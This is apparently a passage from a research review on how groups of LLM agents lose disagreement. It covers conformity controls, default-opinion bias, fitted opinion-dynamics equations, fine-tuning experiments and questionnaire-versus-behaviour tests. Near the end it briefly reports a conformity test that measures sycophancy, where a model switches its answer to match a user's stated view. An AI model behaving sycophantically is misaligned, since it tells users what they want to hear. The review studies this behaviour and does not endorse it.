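Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, used a similar control with multiple-choice exam questions. When five GPT-4o agents disagreed on a question, the researchers told each agent to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. The agents still changed their answers 37% of the time. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer once the agent could see what its peers had chosen. Five copies of one model are more likely to disagree on questions where its answers are unstable, so 37% probably overstates how unstable its answers are in general. The share that changed without seeing peers' answers ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so researchers need to run a new control for every model they use.

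### Conversion instead of compromise

Variance in a divided group falls to 0 whether everyone settles on neutral or one half converts the other. To distinguish these cases, Fadel and colleagues measured how far agents stood from neutral. The average distance was 0.70 in round 1. By round 10, agents in groups had become more extreme, with an average distance of 0.78, while agents in solo runs had become more moderate, with an average of 0.60.

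| How the group run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| All agents held the same stance | 21 |
| Stances differed, but all were on one side or neutral | 32 |
| One to six agents were left on the smaller side | 36 |
| Both sides kept at least seven agents | 9 |
| No more loss than in the solo run | 10 |

In each of the 53 runs in the first two rows, out of 108 in total, every agent that held a stance ended on the same side, although the sides had started out about equal. In each of the 21 unanimous groups, all 25 agents finished at the same end of the scale, either strongly for or strongly against.

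In the statistician Morris DeGroot's classic mathematical model of opinion change, people compromise by repeatedly replacing their opinion with an average of their neighbours' opinions. In groups as balanced as these, that would bring everyone close to neutral. The scoring model tended to rate texts as more extreme than the human annotator did, but it also scored the solo runs, where agents' scores became more moderate.

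The experiment shows that the extra loss comes from reading other agents' texts, but not how reading them causes it. A small imbalance may grow from one round to the next, because if a few more texts favour one side in round 2, every agent reads more arguments for that side in round 3. The model may also have a default opinion that determines which side wins. Fadel and colleagues didn't test either explanation. Chance clearly plays some part, because all three seeds ended in the same category in only 8 of the 36 combinations of model, topic and network.

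Longer debates don't seem to restore disagreement. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), small Llama agents debated without being told to reach agreement, and they ended with more similar positions after seven rounds than after three.

### What the network changed

The three networks differed in who read whom. In the fully connected network, every agent read all 24 others. In the small-world network, the agents formed a ring and each read its six nearest neighbours, with a few links redirected at random to distant agents. The third network had two dense communities of 13 and 12 agents with few links between them.

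Groups in the small world kept the most variance, and only 12 of their 36 runs ended with one side empty, compared with 21 in the fully connected network and 20 in the two-block network. Having fewer neighbours does not seem to explain this, because agents in the two-block network had almost as few as those in the small world, yet their groups ended nearly as uniform as the fully connected ones. The only statistically clear difference was between the fully connected network and the small world, and it disappeared when Fadel and colleagues used the agents' declared stances.

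The two communities almost never became opposing camps. After correction for the number of tests, their average stances differed clearly in only one of the 36 runs. However, Fadel and colleagues had assigned agents to the communities without regard to opinion, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to communities that disagree from the start.

### Experiments in which agents stayed divided

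Some studies have found the opposite. Fadel and colleagues cite work by Piao and colleagues, in which networked agents polarised and clustered with others like themselves, and a study in which echo chambers formed on three types of network.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, varied the personality mix of simulated populations. He ran 991 simulations, nearly all with 100 agents, on a small social network with a feed, likes and followers. Llama-3.1-8B was the main model. Some populations had a high or low average on one Big Five trait. Others had average trait levels overall but differed in how much their members varied. Every five rounds, each agent privately rated its opinion on topics such as gun control from −3 to +3.

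Populations high in agreeableness converged. In a typical run on gun control, one ended with 98 agents on one side and 2 on the other, while a population high in neuroticism stayed split 51 to 49. Over eight runs of each kind, the final variance in opinion averaged 0.30 for agreeable populations, 2.71 for neurotic ones and 1.34 for those with average traits. Agreeable agents had enough opponents to argue with, but only 25 of their 598 replies went to one, compared with 72 of 435 in the average population.

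Varied personalities also preserved disagreement. When all the agents had nearly the same traits, opinion variance across topics fell by 0.77 from a baseline of 1.26, and when their traits varied widely it rose by 0.32. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, because similar agents hardly changed its variance and varied agents lowered it by 0.27. A population based on the personality scores of 320,128 real people ended 0.78 below the baseline. This result is more worrying for realism, although those people were volunteers and not a representative sample.

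Dividing Bin Tareaf's variances by 9 converts them to Fadel and colleagues' scale, which runs from −1 to +1. On that scale, the variance was about 0.30 in the neurotic populations and 0.14 in the baseline. Even the neurotic populations, which were the most divided, therefore varied only about as much as Fadel and colleagues' agents did after writing alone, and the baseline fell within the range of that study's groups. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different topics and measured opinion differently.

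None of Bin Tareaf's 991 simulations ran an agent alone, so his results can't show how much of the division came from conversation and how much was in the personas from the start. A prompt that describes an agent as extremely anxious could produce more extreme answers before the agent has read any posts, and a mixed set of personalities could likewise produce mixed answers. Bin Tareaf did show that neurotic agents weren't more extreme about everything, since their answers on a neutral, non-political topic varied little.

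Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, tested how much division personas can create. They placed 500 agents running on gpt-4o-mini on a simulated Twitter, with personas made from answers to the American National Election Studies. A typical persona included the agent's past vote, its party identification (such as "strong Democrat"), and the people and groups it loved and hated. Agents formed almost no ties across party lines, even though the feed deliberately included posts from the other party. On the real Twitter, about 20% to 33% of follows crossed party lines.

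The researchers then removed the political lines from the personas step by step. Removing the party label and the lists of loves and hates significantly increased ties between Democrats and Republicans, and removing the past vote strengthened the trend. Removing the same lines only from the public profiles that other agents saw made no significant difference. Michailidis and Santos argue that the model treats a description as an instruction, so an agent that "hates" a politician acts on it at every opportunity and becomes a caricature. They measured who followed whom, so the results show that agents avoided the other side, but not whether any agent's opinion changed.

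In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) reported that conversation can even create differences between agents. They placed ten agents without personas or memories on a grid, where they could move around and message others nearby. At the start, nine of the ten had the same type on the Myers-Briggs personality test, which sorts people into 16 types. After 100 steps, the group had five types. Populations that could exchange messages also developed more types than populations that couldn't.

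This may not be a counterexample. These agents began as copies, so they could only become more different, whereas Fadel and colleagues' agents began far apart. The personality test also exaggerates small changes, because the agents scored near the midpoint on three of its four scales, where a few different answers are enough to change the type. And agents that talked to each other did write increasingly similar messages, while each agent's private summary of its own experiences stayed distinct.

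### Design choices that could explain the difference

The persona's instructions about changing one's mind seem to matter most for whether a group keeps disagreeing. Fadel and colleagues told agents they might keep or change their beliefs after hearing others. The strong instruction in the 2023 experiment forbade change, and a list of hated politicians comes close to forbidding it. With the weak instruction, Chuang and colleagues' agents still lost more than a third of their spread of opinion, and Fadel and colleagues' groups converged even though over half of the agents had received it.

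Researchers also use the word "polarisation" for several outcomes. Bin Tareaf found that spread of opinion and separation into camps can move in opposite directions. His near-identical populations had little variance but were more closed, because the few dissenters had hardly any contact with the majority. A researcher who measures only who talks to whom could call such a population polarised, though by variance it would be homogeneous.

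Group size and response format could matter too. Fadel and colleagues cite evidence that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse a model's biases depending on group size. They also cite evidence that agents dividing up a budget kept more diverse opinions when they formed them freely than when they chose from a list. No experiment has varied all these choices together, so their relative importance is unknown.

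### What human groups do

Some convergence is normal when people talk, so a fall in variance is a fault only if it is larger than the fall in comparable human groups. Most of these experiments have no human groups for comparison. *DEBATE* by Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), from largely the same team as the 2023 experiment, does. They recruited 2,832 people in the United States, put them in groups of four, and kept the 697 groups (2,788 people) in which everyone finished and gave valid answers. Each person privately rated a controversial claim on a six-point scale, wrote short posts and chatted with each of the other three members in turn, then rated the claim again.

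The researchers then built an agent for each participant, gave it that person's demographics, initial opinion, reasons and first post, and had the agents simulate the rest of the discussion. In the human groups used for testing, the standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.10, compared with 0.34 in the matching groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents. For opinions expressed in public posts, it fell by 0.08 among humans and 0.18 among agents, but the reported uncertainty of each figure is larger than the difference between them. The private result is therefore stronger evidence, and two other models showed the same pattern.

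People with extreme opinions mostly kept them, while the agents drifted towards the middle of the scale. Both moved towards their latest partner's opinion, but the agents moved further than people did. In Fadel and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, groups moved quickly to one end of the scale, although a third of those groups ran on the same Llama model. The DEBATE agents talked in pairs for three rounds, whereas Fadel and colleagues' agents read between 3 and 24 texts at once for ten rounds. Perhaps agents compromise with a single partner but follow the majority in a larger group, though nobody has tested this directly. The agents lost disagreement in both cases, so that loss is better established than the direction in which opinions move.

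Discussion can also make people more extreme. In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they liked, and Americans, whom they viewed less favourably. Afterwards, the students liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. Psychologists call this strengthening of a group's existing leaning group polarisation. Fadel and colleagues' groups started evenly split, with no leaning to strengthen, so their one-sided endings don't count as a successful simulation of group polarisation.

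### Agents on a public network

Since January 2026, researchers have also been able to watch agents outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a site modelled on the discussion forum Reddit. AI agents write the posts and comments, and humans are meant only to watch. Unlike the agents in most experiments, the agents on Moltbook run on a variety of models.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found no sign that posts on Moltbook were becoming more uniform. The researchers converted each post into a vector that represents its meaning and compared posts over time. The average of these vectors soon became stable, but individual posts stayed far apart. Agents were as likely to move away from the average as towards it. The researchers also compared an agent's last 20 posts before it commented on someone's post with its next 20. The later posts were no closer in meaning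 to the post it had commented on than chance would predict.

Agents on Moltbook rarely converse, so they have little chance to make each other more alike. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 of them for a month. Nearly two-thirds of posts received no comment, and only 0.5% of conversations went as far as a reply to a reply. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, the program puts other agents' texts directly into the prompt in every round.

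The variety on Moltbook doesn't seem to come from stable personas either. Feng and colleagues compared each post with its author's self-description and counted a match if the two were more similar than 95% of random pairings. Only 5.8% of posts matched, barely more than the 5% expected by chance, as did 11% of comments. The match also weakened over an agent's first week. Most of the larger communities did develop recognisable patterns for their posts, so agents conformed somewhat in form.

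These data are weak evidence about opinions, because two posts can be about different subjects without expressing any disagreement. More than half of the posts in Feng and colleagues' data were commands for a token-trading scheme, and humans may account for some of the remaining variety. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Wiz whose title describes Moltbook as a network "any human can control".

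*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) compared Moltbook with human discussions on Reddit and with simulations of those discussions. It measured the average similarity in content between pairs of comments.

| Who wrote the comments | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 0.225 |
| Simulated agents with personas based on Reddit users | 0.458 |
| Simulated agents without personas | 0.541 |

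Personas closed about a quarter of the gap between the simulated agents and people. Discussions on Moltbook were more varied than those of the simulated agents with personas, but less varied than people's. Moltbook may be more varied than the simulations because its agents run on different models, although it also differs from them in its subjects and users.

Chakraborty and colleagues also let agents join online discussions among 221 students. The students' own comments were less similar on average in discussions with agents (0.30 to 0.31) than in discussions without them (0.40). This suggests that agents can prompt people to express a wider range of ideas even when the agents' own range is narrow, but the experiment had only nine discussion threads, so a few unusual ones could have produced the difference.

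## Models of opinion change: separating the default opinion from real influence

Two agents that begin far apart and end close together may have persuaded each other, or each may have drifted separately to their model's default opinion, the stance it takes without an assigned persona or view. Solo runs are one way to distinguish these explanations, and they showed that agents can lose much of their disagreement without talking to anyone. Another way is to fit an equation for stance change to recorded conversations, with a separate term for each possible cause.

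### Models built on averaging

Researchers who study human opinion have used such equations for decades. The simplest is DeGroot's averaging model:

x_i(t + 1) = w_i1·x_1(t) + w_i2·x_2(t) + … + w_in·x_n(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1 and can include a weight for their own opinion. Under fairly mild conditions on who listens to whom, everyone ends up with the same opinion.

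Human groups often stay divided, so Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a pull back to each person's first opinion:

x_i(t + 1) = s_i·(weighted average of the group) + (1 − s_i)·x_i(0)

The number s_i is the person's susceptibility to influence. At 1 the equation is the same as DeGroot's, and at 0 the person's opinion never changes. In a third family, called bounded-confidence models, people average their opinions only with those already close to their own. In their review *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) discuss these models as one explanation of why a population can split into separate clusters.

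Agents sometimes follow the averaging models closely. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model different attitudes to a fictional man and had them discuss "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. A separate program scored how positive each message was, and the researchers estimated the weights that best predicted the next round's scores. DeGroot's model fitted DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly, with a total error of 0.009, compared with 0.11 for Qwen2.5 and 1.10 for Mistral Large. In the Friedkin–Johnsen version, average susceptibility was between 0.82 and 0.98, so the agents gave little weight to their first opinions.

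These errors aren't scaled by how far the opinions moved, so almost any model would have a low error for a group that settled early. He and colleagues also chose Noah because language models have no information about him. That makes averaging easier to study, but it removes most of the default opinion that would compete with averaging on a real topic.

In averaging models, no opinion can leave the range in which the group started. If three agents put the probability of a diagnosis at 50%, 55% and 60%, averaging cannot move any of them to 90%. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested this prediction with groups of three agents that diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. Each agent saw its own last answer and that of one neighbour, then answered again, for five rounds. In 77% of the runs with Llama-3.1-70B, at least one agent's probability for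 the correct disease rose more than 10 percentage points above the group's highest starting value. With Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, this happened in about a quarter of runs.

Pokharel and Dantu then gave each agent a hidden anchor, a fixed position that attracts it whatever its neighbour writes. For Llama, an equation with this anchor, fitted to two runs of a case, explained 44% of the variance in the opinion changes of a third run, compared with about 5% for the averaging models. The anchor did not improve predictions on average for Qwen3, and it made them much worse for gpt-oss. The evidence for a hidden anchor therefore comes mainly from Llama, and Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchor from Llama's answers without looking for it inside the model. The pull wasn't simply towards the truth, since the Llama groups ended with the correct diagnosis in only 43% of runs.

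### One step with a default opinion

If all the agents run on one model, their anchors may lie close together. In the simplest case they share a single default opinion, and an agent's stance changes in each round by

change = pull × (default − own stance) + interaction × (partner's stance − own stance)

Suppose two hypothetical agents have stances of −2 and +1 on a scale from −2 to +2. The default opinion is +1.5, the pull towards it has a strength of 0.5, and the agents' influence on each other has a strength of 0.2. The first agent moves by 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.35, to 0.35. The second moves by 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.35, to 0.65. The table compares these results with those when one of the two forces is absent.

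| | First agent | Second agent | Distance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | −2 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Default and interaction | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Default only | −0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction only | −1.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | −0.5 |

With both forces, the distance falls from 3 to 0.3. It would have fallen to 1.5 even if neither agent had influenced the other, so persuasion explains only part of the drop.

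The distance between two agents' opinions isn't enough to tell whether interaction or the pull of a default opinion brought them closer. After one step, it equals the old distance times (1 − pull − 2 × interaction), so a stronger pull can have the same effect as a stronger interaction. The mean is more informative because it doesn't change when the agents influence each other equally, since their opinions move by equal amounts in opposite directions, but a default opinion pulls it towards itself. A study that reports only a fall in variance therefore omits the mean, which would help most to explain that fall.

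### Two agents, twelve topics, six models

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, estimated these forces from real exchanges between agents. They used twelve statements, three each on scientific consensus (for example, that climate change is an important issue), social controversies (that abortions should be legal), philosophical questions (that humans possess free will) and personal tastes (that pizza is better than sushi). Each statement also had a negated version.

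To create an agent, Brockers and colleagues had the model write a short monologue as someone who, for example, strongly disagrees with the statement. They put this monologue into the agent's prompt as its own thoughts. Two such agents then exchanged three-sentence messages for five rounds. After each round, the program asked both agents how far they agreed with the statement and with its negation, then removed the questions from their memory. It calculated the stance as the average of the five possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. An agent with a 60% chance of answering 1 and a 40% chance of answering 2 has a stance of 1.4. The researchers ran 25 discussions for every combination of topic and starting stances.

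Their equation for the expected change in a stance has four terms:

change = a·(partner − own) + p·(default − own) + g·(2 − own) + h·(opening − own)

- The first term is interaction, which moves an agent towards its partner's current stance.
- The second is the pull of the default opinion, which Brockers and colleagues call "topic bias". The default has a different position for each topic, and its sign flips when the statement is negated.
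- The third is agreement bias, a pull towards +2, "strongly agree", whatever the statement is. If g is negative, the agent tends to disagree with whatever it reads.
- The fourth is anchoring, which applies only to the agent that speaks second. It is a pull towards the stance with which the first speaker opened the discussion.

Each strength also fades over time. It is multiplied by e^(−t/τ), where t is the number of rounds so far and τ is estimated separately for each term. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, τ for interaction was 0.47, so a partner's influence fell to about 12% of its initial strength after one round.

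The negated statements separate the default opinion from agreement bias. A model whose default is that humans have free will should agree with the plain statement and disagree with the negated one. When Brockers and colleagues asked without assigning any opinion, GPT-4o-mini followed this pattern, answering +1.00 to the plain statement and −0.99 to the negated one. Mixtral-8x7B answered +1.00 to both, so its agreement with the plain statement alone does not show a default belief in free will.

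In every model, the default opinion explained more of the changes than any other single term. Most of the movement came in the first round or two, as pairs of agents approached a position that depended on the topic. On climate change, the estimated default was between 1.84 and 1.99, close to strong agreement, in four of the six models. On matters of taste, it was usually nearer to neutral.

On its own, interaction usually explained the second most opinion change, after the default. But in the full equation, its effect tended to be larger than the default's for GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4.1-fast, the two more capable models in the study. Both results can hold because the two influences can pull in the same direction. In the worked example, the first agent's partner and default are both above it, so an equation with only a default term attributes some of the movement caused by the partner to the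 default.

Agents running on GPT-4o-mini and Grok changed their opinions least, and pairs of Grok agents hardly came closer together. At the start of a discussion, the estimated interaction was about a third as strong in GPT-4o-mini as in Qwen2.5-7B, and about a ninth as strong in Grok. The pull toward the default opinion differed even more, at roughly a tenth of Qwen's level in GPT-4o-mini and a thirtieth in Grok. Interaction therefore has a larger share of a much smaller total, which does not mean that stronger models are more influenced by other agents. Capability may not be the reason for these differences, since the two models also differ from the others in training and hosting. Both are also far behind the best models of late 2026.

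Agreement bias differed in size and direction between models, so no single adjustment can correct for it in all of them. In Llama it was about as important as interaction and the default opinion. It was moderately positive in Mixtral and in DolphinMixtral, a version of Mixtral trained to produce less restricted opinions. It was negative in Qwen and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok. Anchoring predicted very little, and in five of the six models it was slightly negative, so the second speaker tended to move away from the first speaker's opening stance.

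Agents sometimes held the default opinion before the discussion began, even when they had been assigned the opposite one. One copy of Llama was told to write as someone who strongly disagrees that vaccinations are necessary, but it wrote that it does "not promote or advocate for anti-vaccination views". The agent built from that text had a stance of +1.99 when it should have been near −2. If a study assigns opposing opinions and never checks them, some of its supposed opponents may agree from the start.

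The default in the equation generally corresponds to the opinion a model gives when asked, but not always. Llama mildly agreed that humans have free will (+0.86) when asked without a persona, while its estimated default in discussions was −1.99. An equation can show that agents drift to a common position without showing that the model would express that position in any other situation.

### Agreement with a statement and with its opposite

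A weak tendency to agree can shift the opinion of a whole population. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents discuss the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after all its parts have been replaced. They chose it because it has no scientifically correct answer. Some populations discussed the statement that the ship remains the same, and others discussed the statement that it becomes different. At each step a program picked two agents, one of which argued for its opinion. The other could accept, reject or ignore the argument, and its stance then changed by at most one point on a seven-point scale.

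In one set of runs, each opinion started with 20 agents. In another, the agents started in two extreme camps. In both sets, the agents ended up agreeing with whichever statement they discussed, whether it said the ship is the same or that it is different, so a default opinion about the ship can't explain agreement with both statements.

Cau and colleagues also counted how often agents accepted an argument, broken down by the opinions of both sides. Agents running on Mistral-7B usually accepted arguments from agents that agreed with the statement and resisted those from agents that disagreed with it, whatever their own stance was. Agents running on Llama-3-8B accepted almost any argument. They could be moved in either direction, so their starting mix of opinions mattered more.

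When all 140 agents began by disagreeing, 101 of them strongly, the Mistral populations still moved towards agreement. The agents can't have picked up agreement from each other, because none of them agreed at the start, and an averaging model would rule this outcome out. The Llama populations stayed on the disagreeing side. With "same", most agents settled on moderate disagreement, and with "different", most remained strongly opposed. So agreement bias doesn't always determine the outcome, at least in a model that also follows a large majority.

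### Default opinions in larger groups

With more than two agents, a researcher can compare the effect of the default opinion with the combined influence of many neighbours. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 30 agents that posted about climate change, gun control or vaccines. They fitted eight equations to the posts and tested each on runs it hadn't been fitted to. The most complete equation combined an agent's current opinion, its neighbours' opinions, its starting opinion and a default shared by all agents. It also let agents give more weight to neighbours who thought like them, a tendency called homophily.

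Adding the default opinion reduced the error in predicting the group's mean opinion by up to 88%. Adding starting opinions and homophily helped little. The starting opinion's weight never exceeded 0.04, although the prompt reminded agents of their assigned stance before every post. The table gives the weights of the neighbours and the default in the fullest equation, and the default's position on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (for). Most of the remaining weight, between 0.60 and 0.70, was on the agent's own current opinion.

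| Model | Topic | Neighbours | Default | Position of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Climate change | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 | Gun control | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | Vaccines | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 | Climate change | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 | Gun control | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 | Vaccines | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 | Climate change | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
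| Gemma 3 | Gun control | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 | Vaccines | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

The default opinion had more weight than the neighbours in all nine cases, though only slightly more for Gemma on gun control. These weights are enough to remove most disagreement without any persuasion. With the Llama weights for climate change, the distance between two agents' opinions would shrink by about 83% in five steps even without the neighbours' influence.

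The default term improved predictions of the mean but hardly changed the error in predicting the variance. The worked example suggests that this is because an equation without a default can still reproduce a fall in variance by averaging neighbours' opinions. It then gets the variance about right through the wrong mechanism, and the error shows only in its predictions of where the group ends up.

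Llama's tiny neighbour weights seem to conflict with the experiments on groups of 25, where Llama was one of the three models whose agents' disagreement usually shrank more when they interacted than when they were alone. This may be because agents in Probine and colleagues' networks saw a random sample of their neighbours' earlier posts, some out of date, while those in the groups of 25 saw all their neighbours' latest texts. The topics also differed, and models probably have firmer default opinions on vaccines than on topics such as immigration. Probine and colleagues also warn that their default term may include effects of the prompts and of the program that scored the posts.

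Linear equations like these may understate how far agents move. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), agents running on Llama 3.2 converged faster and moved further towards the extremes than a Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted.

Newer models can also change an opinion as they put it into words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured this in four models. Two versions of GPT-5.4 exaggerated opinions on both sides, Llama 4 Scout shifted all opinions downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 amplified negative ones. When agents updated their opinions only by averaging, they influenced each other, but with opinions that were already distorted. The lopsided distortions added up over 20 rounds and led groups to a confident but wrong consensus. Pulling each agent back towards its starting opinion kept the error small.

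### Changing the default by further training

A good fit doesn't prove that the model's default opinion causes the drift. A stronger test is to change that default, keep the personas the same, and see whether the agents' opinions shift with it.

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) generated 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas and added a "Default" agent whose whole persona was "You are an American". The agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and rated how serious each problem was from 0 to 10. The Default agent's ratings hardly changed during the debates, while the partisans' ratings drifted towards them. The Default agent leaned Democratic on every topic except immigration, so the Republicans' ratings changed most.

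The partisans drifted in the same direction even when the Default agent took no part, so its arguments can't have been the only cause. Pairs of Republicans who debated each other also became more moderate. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in England, in which Labour and Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing policy with people from their own side.

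For the causal test, the researchers had Mistral 7B answer 100 political questions 20 times each as a Republican. They then trained the model on those 2,000 answers and repeated the debates with the original personas. The agents' ratings shifted in the direction of the training. On climate change, for example, the Republican, Democrat and Default agents all rated the problem as less serious than before. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect.

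Heavier training on Republican answers shifted the Default agent's opinion further. Before training, the agent ended the debate on racism with a rating of 8.4. Four separate copies of the original model, each trained more heavily than the last, ended at 5.1, 4.3, 2.5 and 1.9. Another method, which taught the model to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones, lowered the rating to 0.4. The heaviest version of the ordinary training also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 59% to 49%, but the preference method lowered that score by only two points, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the shift in opinion.

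This is good evidence that agents' opinions depend on the model's own leaning as well as their personas, but weaker evidence about what happens during a conversation. Training on thousands of Republican answers may also have changed how the model plays a Democrat, which would shift the ratings before the conversation began.

The default opinion doesn't determine the outcome of every debate either. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three-way debates with newer models and again found that Republican agents moved towards the neutral one. But when agents of the same party debated each other, their views hardened on some topics. These debates were about specific scenarios, and a separate model scored what the agents wrote, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues had the agents rate themselves. Either change could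 explain the different result.

Brockers and colleagues gave each starting opinion its own default. They collected messages about climate change from Telegram, sorted them into five levels of agreement, and trained a separate version of Mixtral on 725 messages from each level. Agents meant to deny the importance of climate change then ran on the version trained on messages that denied it. In the fitted equation, the position that attracted these agents was now on the disagreeing side. It had not been on that side in any of the untrained models, even for agents whose prompts told them to disagree strongly. The trained agents also tended to respond more to their partners, though this was less certain. Brockers and colleagues tried this with only one model and one topic.

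## Questionnaires compared with behaviour in tasks

The studies described so far measured how much agents' opinions differ. The second failure is a mismatch between what an agent reports about itself and what it does. To test for it, researchers give a model a questionnaire about itself and a task in which it has to make choices, then check whether its answers predict its choices.

### Personality scores and four psychological tests

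Han and colleagues did this with twelve post-trained models. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and another about self-regulation, the ability to plan, stick to goals and resist impulses. In separate conversations, it took text versions of four psychological tests:

- In a card game that measures risk-taking, 32 cards lie face down. Good cards earn points, while a bad card costs points and ends the game. The model states how many cards it wants to turn over.
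- In an association test for bias, the model assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two groups of people, for example Black or White. A score of 0 means that its choices show no stereotyped pattern.
- In a confidence test for honesty, the model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. One score compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.
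- In a conformity test, the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then gets the same dilemma with a comment from a user who thinks the opposite answer is more ethical. The score is the share of dilemmas on which the model switches, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy.

Research on people suggests the direction of most links between traits and behaviour. Conscientious people, for example, tend to take fewer risks, and agreeable people tend to conform more. To get many measurements from each model, Han and colleagues varied the temperature and the opening instruction, which was always neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant". They tested whether models also behaved differently in runs with higher trait scores.

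About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from people, about what chance would produce. That share was highest for agreeableness, at 75%, and lowest for neuroticism, at 30%. Some links depended on model size. Higher agreeableness went with more conformity in larger models, as it does in people, but with less in smaller ones.

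The version of the study for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports the same pattern. It gives the number of models as 18, presumably because it includes base models that had not been post-trained.

Han and colleagues also tried to change behaviour with personas, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." This persona changed how agreeable the models reported being but left their conformity almost unchanged. To measure the effect, the researchers tested how well each score predicted whether the persona was in the prompt, with a coefficient of 0 meaning that the score didn't help. Reported agreeableness had a coefficient of 3.95, so a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52. Conformity had a coefficient of 0.03, which multiplied the odds by only 1.03.

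The wording of the persona prompt made some difference. Across three styles, the coefficient for conformity ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one style had a small but detectable effect. A disciplined persona gave a similar result, raising reported self-regulation without clearly changing play in the card game. Han and colleagues tried to change only these two traits and paired each with a single task.

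### How well traits predict single acts in people

Broad personality traits are poor predictors of single acts in real people too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to their own earlier work in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. In people, the correlation between a trait and one specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20, so the trait rarely explains more than about 4% of the variance in that behaviour. The Big Five describe how people behave across many situations, not in a single one such as a card game. A simulated person whose traits barely predict a single choice may therefore be quite realistic.

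The objection explains why the links were weak, but not why so many were in the opposite direction to the one expected. If a trait and a behaviour had a true correlation of 0.20 and each test used 54 runs, about 30% of the tests would be significant, close to the 24% that Han and colleagues found, but only about one significant result in a thousand would be in the wrong direction. Even with a true correlation of 0.05, only about one in six significant results would be in the wrong direction, whereas nearly half were in the models. This comparison depends on the expected directions, which Han and colleagues compiled from many separate studies of people, but errors in them would have to be very common to produce a nearly even split.

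A second problem, which is harder to dismiss, is that studies of people compare different individuals, whereas Han and colleagues compared runs of one model with small changes in its settings. These runs may hardly differ in any real trait, and if the questionnaire scores vary mostly by chance, they can't predict behaviour.

### Asking about the act itself

For the new study, Kocielnik and colleagues replaced broad traits with questions about the behaviour they were going to measure. They took these from the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to the theory, the best predictor of a deliberate act is the intention to perform it, and three things shape that intention:

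- attitude, or whether the person thinks the act is a good idea
- subjective norm, or whether the person feels that others expect it
- perceived behavioural control, or whether the person feels able to do it

The questions have to specify the act, its target, the setting and the time. A Big Five questionnaire might ask whether someone is cautious in general, while a questionnaire based on this theory asks whether they intend to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, intention correlates with behaviour at about 0.47, according to a meta-analysis that Kocielnik and colleagues cite. Intention therefore explains about 22% of the variance in behaviour, more than five times what a trait usually explains.

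Kocielnik and colleagues tested eleven models on the same four kinds of task. For each task they wrote questions about two policies. In the card game these were avoiding losses and seeking gains, and in the conformity test they were judging independently and deferring to others when unsure. In each run, a model answered questions about one policy and then did the task, without being told to act in line with its answers. The behaviour score measured how well its choices fitted that policy. Each policy was tested with every combination of three temperatures, three random seeds and three opening instructions, which gave 27 runs per policy and 54 for each model on each task.

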